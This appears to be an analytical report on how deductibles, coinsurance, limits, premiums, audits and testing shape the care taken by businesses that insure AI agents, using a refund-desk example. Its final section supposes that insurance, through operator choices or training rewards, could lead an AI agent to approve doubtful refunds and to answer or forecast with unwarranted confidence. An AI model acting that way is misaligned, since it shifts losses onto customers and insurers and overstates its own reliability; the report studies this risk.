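An operator can pay more overall with a slightly smaller deductible. With a $40,000 deductible it drops the review, so the insurer expects to pay $60,000 in 10% of years and charges $6,000. With a $50,000 deductible it keeps the review, so the insurer expects to pay $50,000 in only 4% of years and charges $2,000. Counting the premium, the review and its own share of losses, the operator pays an average of $10,000 a year with the smaller deductible and $7,000 with the larger one. Raising the deductible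 above $50,000 would expose the operator to more risk without making it more careful, since it already does all the checking that the example allows.

### When care changes only how often losses happen

Real losses vary in size. Suppose a refund loss is now equally likely to be $20,000 or $180,000, so the average is still $100,000. Review still cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 10% to 4% but doesn't affect its size. The table compares three policies for the owner from the earlier example, who has $200,000 and values wealth by its square root.

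| Policy terms | Owner's share of a $20,000 loss | Owner's share of a $180,000 loss | Equivalent certain wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 deductible | $20,000 | $80,000 | $192,790 |
| 50% coinsurance | $10,000 | $90,000 | $192,730 |
| $80,000 policy limit | $0 | $100,000 | $192,650 |

All three policies have a $2,000 premium and leave the owner to pay an average of $50,000 per loss, just enough to make review worthwhile. The owner's share varies by $60,000 under the deductible, $80,000 under coinsurance and $100,000 under the limit. The deductible therefore gives the same incentive with the least risk, but because losses are rare, it makes the owner better off by only about $60 to $140 a year.

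If care changes only the chance of a loss, the size of the loss carries no information about how careful the insured was. Holmstrom proved that, in such cases, making the insured pay more for a large loss than a small one adds risk without adding any incentive. Ideally, the owner would pay the same $50,000 after every accident. But after a $20,000 loss, the owner would have to pay the insurer an extra $30,000, so no owner would report it. Parra and Winter show that when the insured can choose not to report a loss, the best available policy is a deductible with full cover above it.

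The proof assumes an insurer indifferent to risk. That is reasonable for an insurer with many unrelated customers, but less so if thousands of its customers run AI agents on the same model, because one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week. An insurer that worried about this would want its customers to share some of the larger losses too.

### When care changes how large losses are

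Some precautions limit the damage from an accident without making it less likely. Parra and Winter contrast burglar alarms, which make a theft less likely, with fire sprinklers, which make a fire less costly. At the refund desk, the equivalent of a sprinkler is a rollback tool that cancels wrong refunds before the money leaves the account.

Suppose accidents now happen in 10% of years whatever the operator does. Without the tool, half of them cost $20,000 and half cost $180,000. With it, a fifth cost $180,000 and the rest cost $20,000. The tool turns a large loss into a small one in 3% of years, which reduces losses by an average of $4,800 a year. It costs $2,500 a year, so an uninsured operator would buy it.

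A tool that limits damage saves an insured operator only the difference between what it pays after a large loss and what it pays after a small one. With the $80,000 deductible, that difference is $60,000, so the tool saves the operator $1,800 a year and the operator doesn't buy it. Coinsurance of 50% raises the saving to $2,400, which is still too little. With the $80,000 limit, the saving is $3,000 and the operator buys the tool. This reverses the ranking from the previous example. A $20,000 deductible would do even worse than the $80,000 one, because the operator would pay $20,000 after every accident and save nothing by limiting the damage.

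Parra and Winter find that the best policy in this case covers small losses in full and leaves the insured with part of the larger ones. The insured can't affect whether an accident happens, so there is no point in charging it for having one. In their equations, the insurer would pay out more than the loss after a small accident. They rule that out because the insured could then profit by causing one, a danger Aetna had warned its representatives about in 1867.

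Insurers don't sell policies that cover small losses in full and large ones in part. Parra and Winter take their result as a sign that deductibles are a poor way to encourage people to limit damage, not as a prediction that insurers would sell such policies. Insurers may still want deductibles for other reasons. If verifying a loss costs money, for instance, it makes sense to pay only for losses above a certain size.

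Most care affects both the chance and the size of a loss. Driving more slowly, for example, makes a crash less likely and less severe. Holmstrom shows that the best policy then usually makes the insured bear a deductible for any accident plus a share of the loss above it.

An insurer can also pay a fixed sum after an agreed event, whatever the loss. Parra and Winter's example is the cover that some credit cards offer for delayed luggage, where the insurer can't tell what the delay cost the traveller. The traveller bears every extra dollar of the loss and so has a full incentive to pack essentials in a carry-on bag. A policy that paid $50,000 after any refund accident would likewise give the operator the full $4,800 a year from its rollback tool. But the operator would make a $30,000 profit if the accident cost only $20,000, so such a policy would suit only events that an operator can't easily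 cause.

### The policy limit

A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay, and the insured bears everything above it. An operator with a $1 million limit has no financial reason to cut a loss from $900,000 to $500,000, but it does have one to stop a $1 million loss from growing to $2 million. The limit therefore encourages precautions against the largest losses, such as a cap on what an AI agent can spend in a day. But it does so by leaving the operator to bear part of those losses, which are the ones people most want insurance for.

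Incentives are probably not the main reason for limits. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, attribute limits to bankruptcy law and deductibles to moral hazard. A company with $200,000 of assets can lose only $200,000, however much harm it causes. Cover for a $5 million claim would mostly protect the victims, so the company has little reason to pay for it. In Parra and Winter's model of such a company, the buyer chooses full cover for losses up to a certain size and none beyond it.

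A limit is also a weaker incentive for an owner with few assets. The owner in the example had $200,000 and could pay the $100,000 of loss above the limit. An owner with $30,000 would lose $30,000 and leave the rest unpaid, so the rollback tool would save that owner only $900 a year.

### What American home insurance contracts reveal

In *Economics of Property Insurance*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Jung and Jung (2025) tried to measure how much moral hazard costs in practice. They matched the terms of almost 8.7 million American home policies with estimates of the disaster risk at each property. The most common deductible was $1,000. The median deductible was only about 0.3% of the cost of rebuilding the home, but about two-thirds of damage events cost less than the deductible, so the household paid for them in full.

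Limits hardly mattered, because the median policy would pay up to 77% of the cost of rebuilding and the median home had only a 1% chance in any year of losing more than 1.4% of that cost. This would not carry over to liability for an AI agent's mistakes, because the harm an agent can do to other people isn't capped, as the loss on a house is by the house's value.

Jung and Jung could not observe how much damage neglect causes, so they estimated it with a model based on Holmstrom's. The household either looks after its home, at some cost to itself, or neglects it, and the insurer can't tell which. The insurer offers the most profitable policy that the household will accept and that still makes looking after the home worthwhile. If insurers do choose policies this way, a researcher can work backwards from the terms of real policies to the damage that neglect would cause. Jung and Jung estimate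 that neglect would multiply expected damage by 3.3, or add $1,107 a year for the median household.

In their model, moral hazard costs the insurer only about $7 a year per policy in lost profit, because it can't see how careful the household is and so has to offer partial cover. That is 0.7% of the risk premium, the amount households pay beyond their expected payouts. The model also implies that households would be much less careful with full cover, and that damage would more than triple. The lost profit is small because a modest deductible is a cheap way to prevent this.

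With the deductible, households keep about 29% of their expected losses on average. Some policies pull that average up, and under the median policy the retained losses equal only 12% of the expected payout. Jung and Jung also calculate that if a law required full cover, the payouts on about 46% of the policies would exceed the most that the household would be willing to pay for the policy, and insurers would stop selling them.

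These figures depend heavily on the model, because Jung and Jung do not observe whether people look after their homes. They attribute the whole deductible to moral hazard, but insurers also use deductibles to avoid handling small claims. They count all of the premium above expected payouts as the price of risk, although some of it pays for the insurer's staff and offices. The damage estimates cover disasters such as storms, wildfires and earthquakes, where neglect probably matters less than it does for a kitchen fire, so a multiple of 3.3 looks high.

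Two patterns support the estimates. The calculated cost of moral hazard is higher for owners who had borrowed more of their home's value, and so had less of their own money in it, and lower in states where owners have to show the condition of the roof or structure before they can get cover. A model that captured nothing about care would be unlikely to produce both patterns, though they don't prove that the $7 is right.

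Home insurers could set sensible deductibles partly because they had a loss estimate for each house. An insurer of AI agents has to choose the deductible without knowing how often an operator's agent fails or what the operator's precautions cost. In the refund desk example, if the insurer guessed a deductible of $40,000 instead of $50,000, the operator would stop reviewing refunds entirely.

### What an AI operator's care changes

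Operators of AI agents take care both to prevent faults and to limit the loss from each one. Testing an agent before release and keeping its reference documents up to date mostly make faults less common. Narrow permissions, spending caps, rollback, close monitoring and the ability to switch the agent off quickly limit what each fault can cost. Human review does both, because it stops individual errors and can reveal a fault early.

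An insurer could ask to see an operator's spending cap and write it into the contract, but thorough testing is much harder to define. If insurers can require caps and permissions directly, the remaining care they can't observe mostly affects how often faults happen, and a deductible is a good way to encourage it. The exception is how quickly an operator reacts once something has gone wrong, which is hard to specify in advance and affects only the size of the loss. Encouraging a quick reaction therefore requires coinsurance above the deductible.

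Rollback and emergency shutdowns, like investigations of early warnings, should cost the operator as little as possible. An insurer could pay for them in full and apply the deductible only to the money lost.

### One fault, thousands of errors

A human clerk who misreads a refund rule makes mistakes one at a time, and colleagues may read the rule correctly, but an AI agent with a faulty instruction can repeat the same mistake in every conversation. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2,000 refunds of $90 each, a total of $180,000. The insurer's payment depends on whether the policy treats this as one loss or as 2,000.

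| Policy terms | Insurer pays if it is one loss | Insurer pays if each refund is a separate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 deductible per loss | $100,000 | $0 |
| 50% coinsurance | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| $80,000 limit per loss | $80,000 | $180,000 |

If the policy counts each refund as a separate loss, the deductible leaves the operator uninsured. The limit then has no effect, and the operator is fully covered, unless the policy also caps the total for the year. Only coinsurance gives the same result whether the policy counts refunds separately or together.

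The counting rule also affects what the operator does while the fault is running. If the refunds count as one loss under the $80,000 deductible, the operator uses up the deductible after 889 refunds and loses nothing more by leaving the agent on. Under 50% coinsurance it loses $45 on every further refund, so it still has a reason to switch the agent off.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in human selling. In Britain, banks' advisers persuaded many customers to leave their employers' pension schemes for private pensions without properly comparing the two. Lloyds TSB faced around 22,000 such claims, according to Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. The claims totalled about £125 million, and none exceeded £35,000, according to a note on the case by the law firm CMS. The bank's insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim, so the insurer owed nothing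 unless the claims counted as one.

Under the policy, claims counted as one if they resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The bank argued that the claims all came from its failure to train its advisers. Two courts accepted that the claims counted as one, but in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously for the insurer because each claim arose from a separate breach of the selling rules.

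Different wording can produce the opposite result. Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words*, a barrister's guide to these cases, explains that when a policy groups losses by their "originating cause", a court can look for an underlying reason, such as poor training. Under similar wording, a court treated repeated thefts and vandalism at the Port of Sunderland as one loss because the port's inadequate security led to them all. The test is much narrower when a policy groups losses by "event", and in one case 32 negligently written contracts did not count as an event.

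The guide also describes a case in which several underwriters made similar mistakes, but the mistakes had no single originating cause because each underwriter had used their own judgment. A misunderstanding they had reached together could have counted as a single cause. Copies of an AI agent that share a faulty instruction look more like people who share a misunderstanding than people who decide separately, so a court would probably group their errors under the wider wording. Under the narrower wording, the pension ruling suggests that each wrong refund could count separately.

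Lord Hobhouse, one of the judges in the Lloyds TSB case, pointed out that the same grouping clause can help the insured with the deductible and the insurer with the limit. An operator can't know how much of a loss it will bear until it knows how the policy counts losses. If it wrongly believes that the policy covers a run of small errors, it may check too little. A policy for AI agents could avoid this by counting all errors from the same faulty instruction, model version or configuration as one loss.

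### Why liability cover may need a smaller share

Most of the examples so far involve losses of an operator's own money. When an operator buys insurance against claims from other people, a court may have to decide whether it was careless, and that changes how much loss the insurer should leave with the operator.

Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, tried to explain why American doctors carried almost complete malpractice cover, usually with no deductible or coinsurance. In theory, they had no reason to buy cover because they were liable only if they had been negligent. Like Shavell, Danzon argued that they bought it because courts made mistakes.

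Courts sometimes hold careful doctors liable. If most claims are of this kind, extra care prevents few of them, and a deductible mainly makes doctors pay for bad luck. Danzon concluded that the insured's share should be smaller when more of the claims are unjustified and when it costs the insurer more to identify them. An insurer could instead review each claim and charge a share only where the doctor had been negligent. But the insurer would save money whenever it found negligence, so it would be tempted to find it every time.

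Danzon also argues that leaving part of the loss with the insured can weaken the legal defence. A liability insurer usually pays for the lawyers as well as the damages, and decides how hard to fight. If it bears only half of the damages, it gains only 50 cents for every dollar of damages its lawyers avoid, so it will spend too little on defending the claim. With a deductible, it has little reason to fight a claim that it can settle for less than the deductible, because the doctor pays the settlement. A weaker defence could encourage more claims. Among malpractice claims closed between 1975 and 1978, 51% ended with no payment, after an average of $3,075 in defence costs, and Danzon argues that this spending made sense mainly because it deterred other claims.

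Doctors also bore losses that no insurer repaid, such as lost time and damage to their reputation. Danzon used countersuits to estimate these losses roughly. By 1981, doctors who successfully sued over baseless claims had won between $2,000 and $35,000. These losses worked like a deductible, but without weakening the insurer's reason to defend the case.

The theory does not fully explain the facts, because lawyers, architects and engineers commonly had deductibles in policies that also covered legal defence. Machine tool makers reported an average deductible of $80,000 in 1978. Danzon therefore added an explanation specific to medicine. The fees health insurers paid doctors reflected average malpractice premiums but not what an individual doctor paid out of pocket, so doctors as a group had a reason to prefer high premiums and low deductibles.

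The insurance that suited doctors may not have suited patients. Danzon estimated that at most one in five cases of malpractice led to a claim, and that fewer than half of those claims ended in compensation. Careless doctors therefore usually escaped liability, which made it cheaper for them to insure against some injuries than to prevent them. Even so, she doubted that a compulsory deductible would necessarily make them more careful. A doctor who expects to lose more money has a stronger reason to prevent injuries, but is also poorer and finds prevention harder to afford. She called any conclusion about the best policy tentative, because spending on lawyers can change the outcome of a case.

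Her argument doesn't apply to money that an AI agent pays out of its operator's own account. No court has to decide who was careless and there is no claim to defend, so the operator can bear a large share of the loss without weakening anyone's defence. Her argument does apply when a customer sues over a chatbot's wrong answer. But an operator can keep a complete log of what its agent did and which checks ran, and that is a better record than exists for most consultations with a doctor. An insurer with access to the log could separate careless operators from unlucky ones more cheaply than a malpractice insurer could, and charge a deductible only to the careless ones. An independent reviewer would have to decide who was careless, so that the insurer couldn't find carelessness every time.

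## Premiums, audits and conditions: how insurers can restore care

Deductibles, coinsurance and limits restore care by leaving the operator with part of the loss. An insurer can instead cover the whole loss and encourage care by charging less to operators that take precautions, charging more after a claim, or refusing to pay an operator that skipped a check it had promised to make.

At the refund desk, a fully insured operator drops the $3,000 review, even though it would cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 4%. The table shows what each of the insurer's tools must achieve for a company that considers only average costs to keep the review.

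| What the insurer does | The operator keeps the review if | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Charges less to operators that review | the discount is more than $3,000 | a fair discount is $6,000, the fall in expected payouts |
| Audits one operator in ten and fines those that skip review | the fine is at least $30,000 | 10% × $30,000 = $3,000 |
| Raises later premiums after a claim | the increases add up to at least $50,000 | 6% × $50,000 = $3,000 |
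| Refuses to pay operators that skipped review | a refusal is at least 30% likely | 10% × 30% × $100,000 = $3,000 |

### Discounts and spot checks

As in Shavell's example of an observed precaution, a discount works best when the insurer can see the review. A company whose review would cost $8,000 would rightly turn down the $6,000 discount, since its review costs more than it saves. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) count this choice as an advantage over government rules. A regulator usually requires a precaution of everyone or of no one, whereas an insurer can put a price on it and let each company decide.

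Review saves $6,000 and costs $3,000, so verifying it must cost the insurer less than $3,000 a year per operator to leave any gain. If an audit costs $10,000 and the insurer audits one operator in ten each year, the average cost is $1,000 per operator. But an operator that takes the discount and secretly skips review saves $3,000 a year, so with a one-in-ten chance of an audit, only a fine of $30,000 or more will deter it. If the worst penalty is repaying the $6,000 discount, the insurer has to audit half of the operators every year.

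### Checking after a claim

An insurer can avoid most of this cost by waiting until a customer makes a claim. According to the Cato Institute article, insurers can accept the answers on an application as true and examine them closely only then. If an answer was materially false and the insurer relied on it, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. When every refund company keeps its review, only 4% suffer a loss in a given year, so the insurer investigates one customer in 25.

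If the insurer refuses 30% of claims from operators that skipped review, skipping costs an operator an average of $3,000 a year, the same as review. Careful operators lose nothing to refusals if the insurer never refuses a valid claim. If it wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten, they lose an average of $400 a year, and the insurer has to refuse 34% of careless operators' claims to make skipping cost as much as being careful. If it couldn't tell the two groups apart at all, it would have to refuse half of all claims at random, which on average would leave operators with the same losses as 50% coinsurance.

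As with malpractice claims, the insurer is tempted to find fault every time. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that some insurers may deliberately ask vague questions so they can find a false answer later, and they rely on the courts to penalise the worst offenders. An operator's logs would help settle such disputes, especially if they record how long a person spent on each refund.

The threat of refusal is weaker against a company with few assets. An owner with $30,000 can lose only that much, so even certain refusal costs the owner just $3,000 a year on average, which is no more than review costs. A discount still works for this owner because it lowers the premium every year.

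### Higher premiums after a claim

For experience rating to restore care at the refund desk, the extra premiums after a claim must add up to $50,000, half the loss. Whether an insurer could charge that much depends on what it learns from a claim.

Parra and Winter show that if the insurer knows exactly how risky a company is, and only the company's care is hidden, the company takes only as much care under repeated one-year policies as under a single one. The insurer has already worked out how careful the company will be under the terms on offer, so a claim gives it no reason to expect more claims. If it raised the premium anyway, a rival would offer the old price. The company knows this, so the prospect of a higher premium doesn't make it more careful.

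The result changes if the insurer is also learning how risky the company is. One refund desk may run an AI agent that handles unusual requests badly, without the company or the insurer knowing it yet. A claim is then evidence of a weak AI agent, and the insurer raises the premium. The company can make that less likely by taking care, so it has a reason to do so even with full cover. In Parra and Winter's two-year example, care in the first year rises until

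*c*′(*a*) = *f*(*k* − *a*) × (*ρ*₂₁ − *ρ*₂₀)

Here *c*′(*a*) is the cost of a little more care, and *f*(*k* − *a*) is how much that care lowers the chance of a claim. The term in brackets is how much a claim raises next year's premium. The refund desk's condition, $3,000 = 6% × $50,000, is the same rule applied to an all-or-nothing precaution.

Insurers expect this extra care and allow for it when they judge a clean record. The company still has to keep it up, because taking less care would make it look riskier than it is. In the second year it takes no care, because it has no future premium to protect. Parra and Winter suspect that over many years a company might even take too much care to keep its record clean.

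The penalty in their example is severe because they leave out luck. In it, one accident proves that another will follow, so the next premium equals the whole loss. With luck included, the penalty can be small. Suppose that, even with review, half of the refund companies have a 1% yearly chance of a loss and the other half 7%, for an average of 4%. The fair premium then rises from $4,000 to $6,250 after a claim and falls to about $3,910 after a clean year. At $2,340 a year, the difference would take more than 20 years to add up to $50,000. An insurer also can't easily charge more than the claim justifies. The owner with $200,000 valued full cover, with review priced in, at only about $700 a year more than no cover, so a large surcharge would lead that owner to cancel.

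Experience rating should therefore work better where losses are small and frequent. American employers buy workers' compensation insurance to cover injuries at work, and insurers have long adjusted each employer's premiums to its claims record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms, probably because a large firm has enough injuries for its record to show how safe it is.

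Insurers can also use later premiums to spread the operator's own share of a loss over time. Parra and Winter describe a 1985 model by Rogerson in which insurers can borrow and save but their customers can't. The best long-term contract then raises premiums after a loss, because several small payments hurt less than one large one. An operator bearing $50,000 of a loss could pay an extra $10,000 a year for five years. But it would cancel after the loss unless it had committed to staying, and Parra and Winter note that such long-term contracts are very rare.

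### Whether insurers reduce harm overall

Even a perfect discount only restores the review that an uninsured refund company would have bought. Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers can make customers safer than they would be without insurance.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can restore care. Insurers often know more than their customers about preventing losses, and one that finds cheap precautions can win business with lower premiums. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models. Some precautions also protect people other than the buyer. Hidden transmitters that help recover stolen cars discourage thieves in general, so individual owners buy too few of them. An insurer that covers many cars gains from each transmitter, and insurers often offer a 20% discount for fitting one.

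Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against this view in 2022. According to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), critics like them see insurers' efforts as a patch on a problem that insurance created. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition weakens insurers' incentive to prevent losses. If an insurer spends $10,000 on a checking tool that saves it $6,000 a year at one company, it needs to keep that customer for nearly two years to recover the money. But after the first year, a rival can offer the newly safer company a lower premium.

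Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in risk persisting, because nobody insures against a danger that has gone away. Each insurer still gains in the short term from safer customers, and rival insurers would have to coordinate to act on the long-term interest. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately raise risk.

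*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a framework for deciding when each side is right. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but he did the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

In Trout's account, companies that were perfectly informed and paid for all the harm they caused would take the right amount of care without insurance, and insurance could not improve on it. Real companies may take too little care because they are short of assets, under pressure from competitors, expecting a government rescue or overconfident. Insurance reduces their care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's discounts, inspections and conditions increase it. Trout calls the overall result a net regulatory effect if care increases and a net hazard effect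 if it decreases.

Insurance can make a company more careful when its manager underestimates the value of review. The refund manager would skip review if uninsured, but a $6,000 discount makes it worth buying whatever the manager believes about accidents. Insurance does nothing for victims who never sue, however, because a liability insurer gains no more than the operator does by preventing that harm.

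According to Trout, insurers can do least to improve care where the harm is everyday and falls on customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and most where rare disasters hurt outsiders. He uses this to argue that leading AI developers should be required to carry disaster cover. For an operator's ordinary errors, the same reasoning implies that insurers will often struggle to do more than offset the moral hazard they create.

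Trout cites evidence that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies pollute more, or at best reduced pollution slightly, while insurance against large spills and leaks seems to have reduced harm. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what its inspectors find. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But government inspectors supervised the same plants throughout, so it's unclear how much the insurers contributed.

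How much insurers do to prevent losses depends on the customer. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, since safety audits cost too much to repeat across many small policies. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, as critics also accept. So do mutuals, which are owned by their customers, because the savings from fewer accidents go back to the companies that prevented them. A small refund company buying a standard policy from a general insurer would get the least help.

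A liability insurer can cut its payouts by making customers safer, but also by making them harder to sue. Trout calls that second outcome the worst way for the approach to fail, and his examples include cyber insurance.

### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks. It grew out of policies that paid the legal costs of data breaches, after a 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal information. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and reward companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, conclude that this did not happen. Schwarcz is also one of the two critics from 2022.

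Insurers asked applicants dozens of questions about their security, and some required measures such as encryption or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But a questionnaire is a poor check on how a measure works in practice. A company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication while a few old accounts still open with a password alone. Thorough technical inspections would catch this, but Schwarcz and Wolff report in a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), that many insurers avoided them because they feared annoying customers and losing them to competitors.

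Because insurers could not measure security, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore paid about the same as before. Under this pricing, the operator in the refund example gets no discount for its review, so it drops the review.

Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. They often supplied the lawyers who ran the investigation after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes did not want a written record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained it. Trout agrees that this happens and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. Such secrecy makes another attack more likely, though it reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit.

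In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff treat this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the unforeseen effects of the pandemic and cites the years before and after it. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, less than in earlier years. That share has since returned to its pre-pandemic level.

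That record shows that cyber insurers can make a profit, but not that they make customers more secure. An insurer can keep payouts in line with premiums by charging everyone more and excluding the worst events, and Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers rely heavily on exclusions. His stronger argument is that the market has recently changed. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, and they have agreed on some measures to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder.

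Neither side bases its case on comparing breaches at similar companies with and without cover, so the net effect on security remains uncertain. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument about the market's first two decades, when most insurers had no way to reward good security. It is harder to tell whether scanning has changed that, because attackers' methods and companies' defences have changed at the same time.

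Trout also argues that even crude pricing can discourage excessive activity, because a premium that grows with revenue or the scale of a company's operations makes expansion more expensive, even if it doesn't make operators more careful. An operator whose premium depended on the number of refunds its AI agent handled would think harder about expanding the service, but it would still have no financial reason to review the refunds.

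Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the experience of cyber insurers. Companies rarely have to report AI failures and have strong reasons to hide them. Experts agree only in broad terms on how to make AI systems safe, so insurers don't know which measures to require. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, which gives insurers less chance to build expertise in any one of them. They make exceptions for crashes involving self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide, and for guarantees on narrow, well-established AI tasks. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests. Trout also supports reporting rules, since insurers and their customers have less room for legal manoeuvring when they have to disclose what went wrong.

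The refund desk falls between these cases. Outsiders rarely learn of its errors, but the operator's payment records contain every refund, and the operator has to disclose a loss to claim for it. Insurers know least about the losses that operators absorb themselves, including everything below the deductible.

### Why past claims are a poor guide to AI agents

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover, then expand it as several years of claims improve their estimates. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that this won't work for AI agents. They note that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, so claims data come from systems that companies have already replaced. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers that could profit from insuring AI agents, though others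 come from universities and AI companies.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% and a 10% yearly loss rate, an insurer needs about 280 refund companies with review and 280 without, each observed for a full year. If the developer updates the underlying model twice in that time, most of the record concerns AI agents that no longer exist. Experience rating, which relies on learning from a single company's history, works less well for the same reason, because a claim caused by last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

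A company's clean claims record can also mislead an insurer, because it gives very little information about faults shared with other companies. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Hundreds of insured companies could therefore go years with few claims and then all suffer the same fault in one week.

But insurers have priced risks without a history of claims. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the period estimated one in 20,000 years. AI agents are much easier to study than reactors, because an insurer can make one fail on purpose at little cost. Testers can send an AI agent thousands of difficult refund requests in an afternoon and count how many it wrongly approves. Trout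 and colleagues recommend using scores from such tests to set premiums, repeating the tests during the policy, and working with model suppliers to monitor customers' usage and safeguards.

Insurers can use testing to give discounts for precautions that would take years to show up in a claims record. Testing also makes frequent checks affordable, since an automatic test could cost far less than $3,000, the price at which checking uses up the gain from review. However, a high score applies only to the version and settings tested. An operator could widen the AI agent's permissions the next day, so the insurer needs to hear about changes or repeat the test after each one.

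Testing only the AI agent also leaves out the person who is supposed to review its decisions. An insurer could measure that person's attention by slipping a few bad requests into the queue, and base the premium on how many the reviewer stops. Operators may object to such inspections, as cyber insurance customers did, and few American drivers completed the monitoring that would have earned them a discount. Operators with careful reviewers have the most to gain from accepting inspection, so an insurer could reasonably charge more to those that refuse.

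## Whether AI models respond to losses

Discounts, audits and higher premiums act on the operator. An insurance policy can affect the AI agent itself through the operator's choices, what the operator tells the model about the stakes, or the reward used to train the model.

### How a policy could reach the AI agent

An insured operator may drop human review, widen the AI agent's permissions, switch to a cheaper model or let the agent answer when it is less sure. More errors then reach customers, even though no individual model has changed. Managers make these choices, so the evidence from banks, drivers and patients applies directly. But Trout notes that people who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more or dislike risk more. An operator worried enough to insure its AI agents may also test them thoroughly.

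An operator can also state the stakes in the model's instructions, for example that a wrong refund costs the company $90, or that an insurer covers such errors. An AI agent with access to company files might find the insurance policy on its own. In both cases, the policy matters only if the model's behaviour changes with the stakes it reads about.

Training can make a model less careful about insured losses even if the model is never told about the insurance. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually gives more of the kind that earned high rewards. Suppose a company trains its refund agent further on its own records and sets the penalty for each wrong refund at the amount it paid after insurance. Insurance then lowers the penalty, and the agent learns to approve doubtful requests. The developer of a general-purpose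 model is unlikely to do this, because it trains the model before its customers have chosen their insurance.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 9 and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%. For any penalty *λ*, answering is worthwhile if

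*p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a recognition system should withhold a decision.

If an insurer pays 80% of the penalty for a premium fixed in advance, a wrong answer loses the operator only 1.8 points, and the threshold falls to 1.8/2.8, or about 64%. With full cover, the penalty and the threshold are both zero, so any guess is worth making. The last column of the table includes the cost of abstaining, since a member of staff usually has to deal with the request.

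| Share of the penalty the insurer pays | Penalty left with the operator | Answer if confidence is above | The same, if abstaining costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 82% | 64% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 64% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 31% | always answer |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | always answer |

If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and answering without cover loses an average of 2 points, the model should abstain. With 80% cover, the operator gains an average of 0.16 points from answering, while the insurer loses 2.16. If abstaining means paying a person to look at the question, at a loss of 1 point, an operator with 95% cover loses less by letting the agent give an answer that is certainly wrong.

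Coinsurance and deductibles affect the confidence threshold differently when some errors cause larger losses than others. Suppose a wrong answer about opening hours loses 1 point and a wrong answer about refund rules loses 99. An uninsured operator wants the agent to be at least 50% confident before it answers about opening hours and 99% confident before it answers about refund rules. If the operator bears 20% of every loss, these thresholds fall to 17% and 95%. If it bears only the first 1.8 points of each loss, they are 50% and 64%. The deductible therefore makes the operator much less careful about answers that risk large losses, but not about trivial ones, just as a deductible gave the refund desk little reason to buy a rollback tool.

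### Forecasts that claim too much

Some AI agents give a probability, such as the chance that a refund request is genuine. The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

A forecaster who believes a request is 80% likely to be genuine, and says so, loses 0.04 if it is genuine and 0.64 if it isn't, for an average of 0.16. Claiming to be certain that it is genuine loses nothing if that's right and 1 if it's wrong, for an average of 0.20, so the honest forecast is better. The table shows what happens when an insurer covers part of the loss. The last column gives the value of a check that would establish whether the request is genuine before the forecast is made.

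| What the forecaster bears | Average loss if it says 80% | If it says 100% | If it says 50% | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 25% of every loss | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
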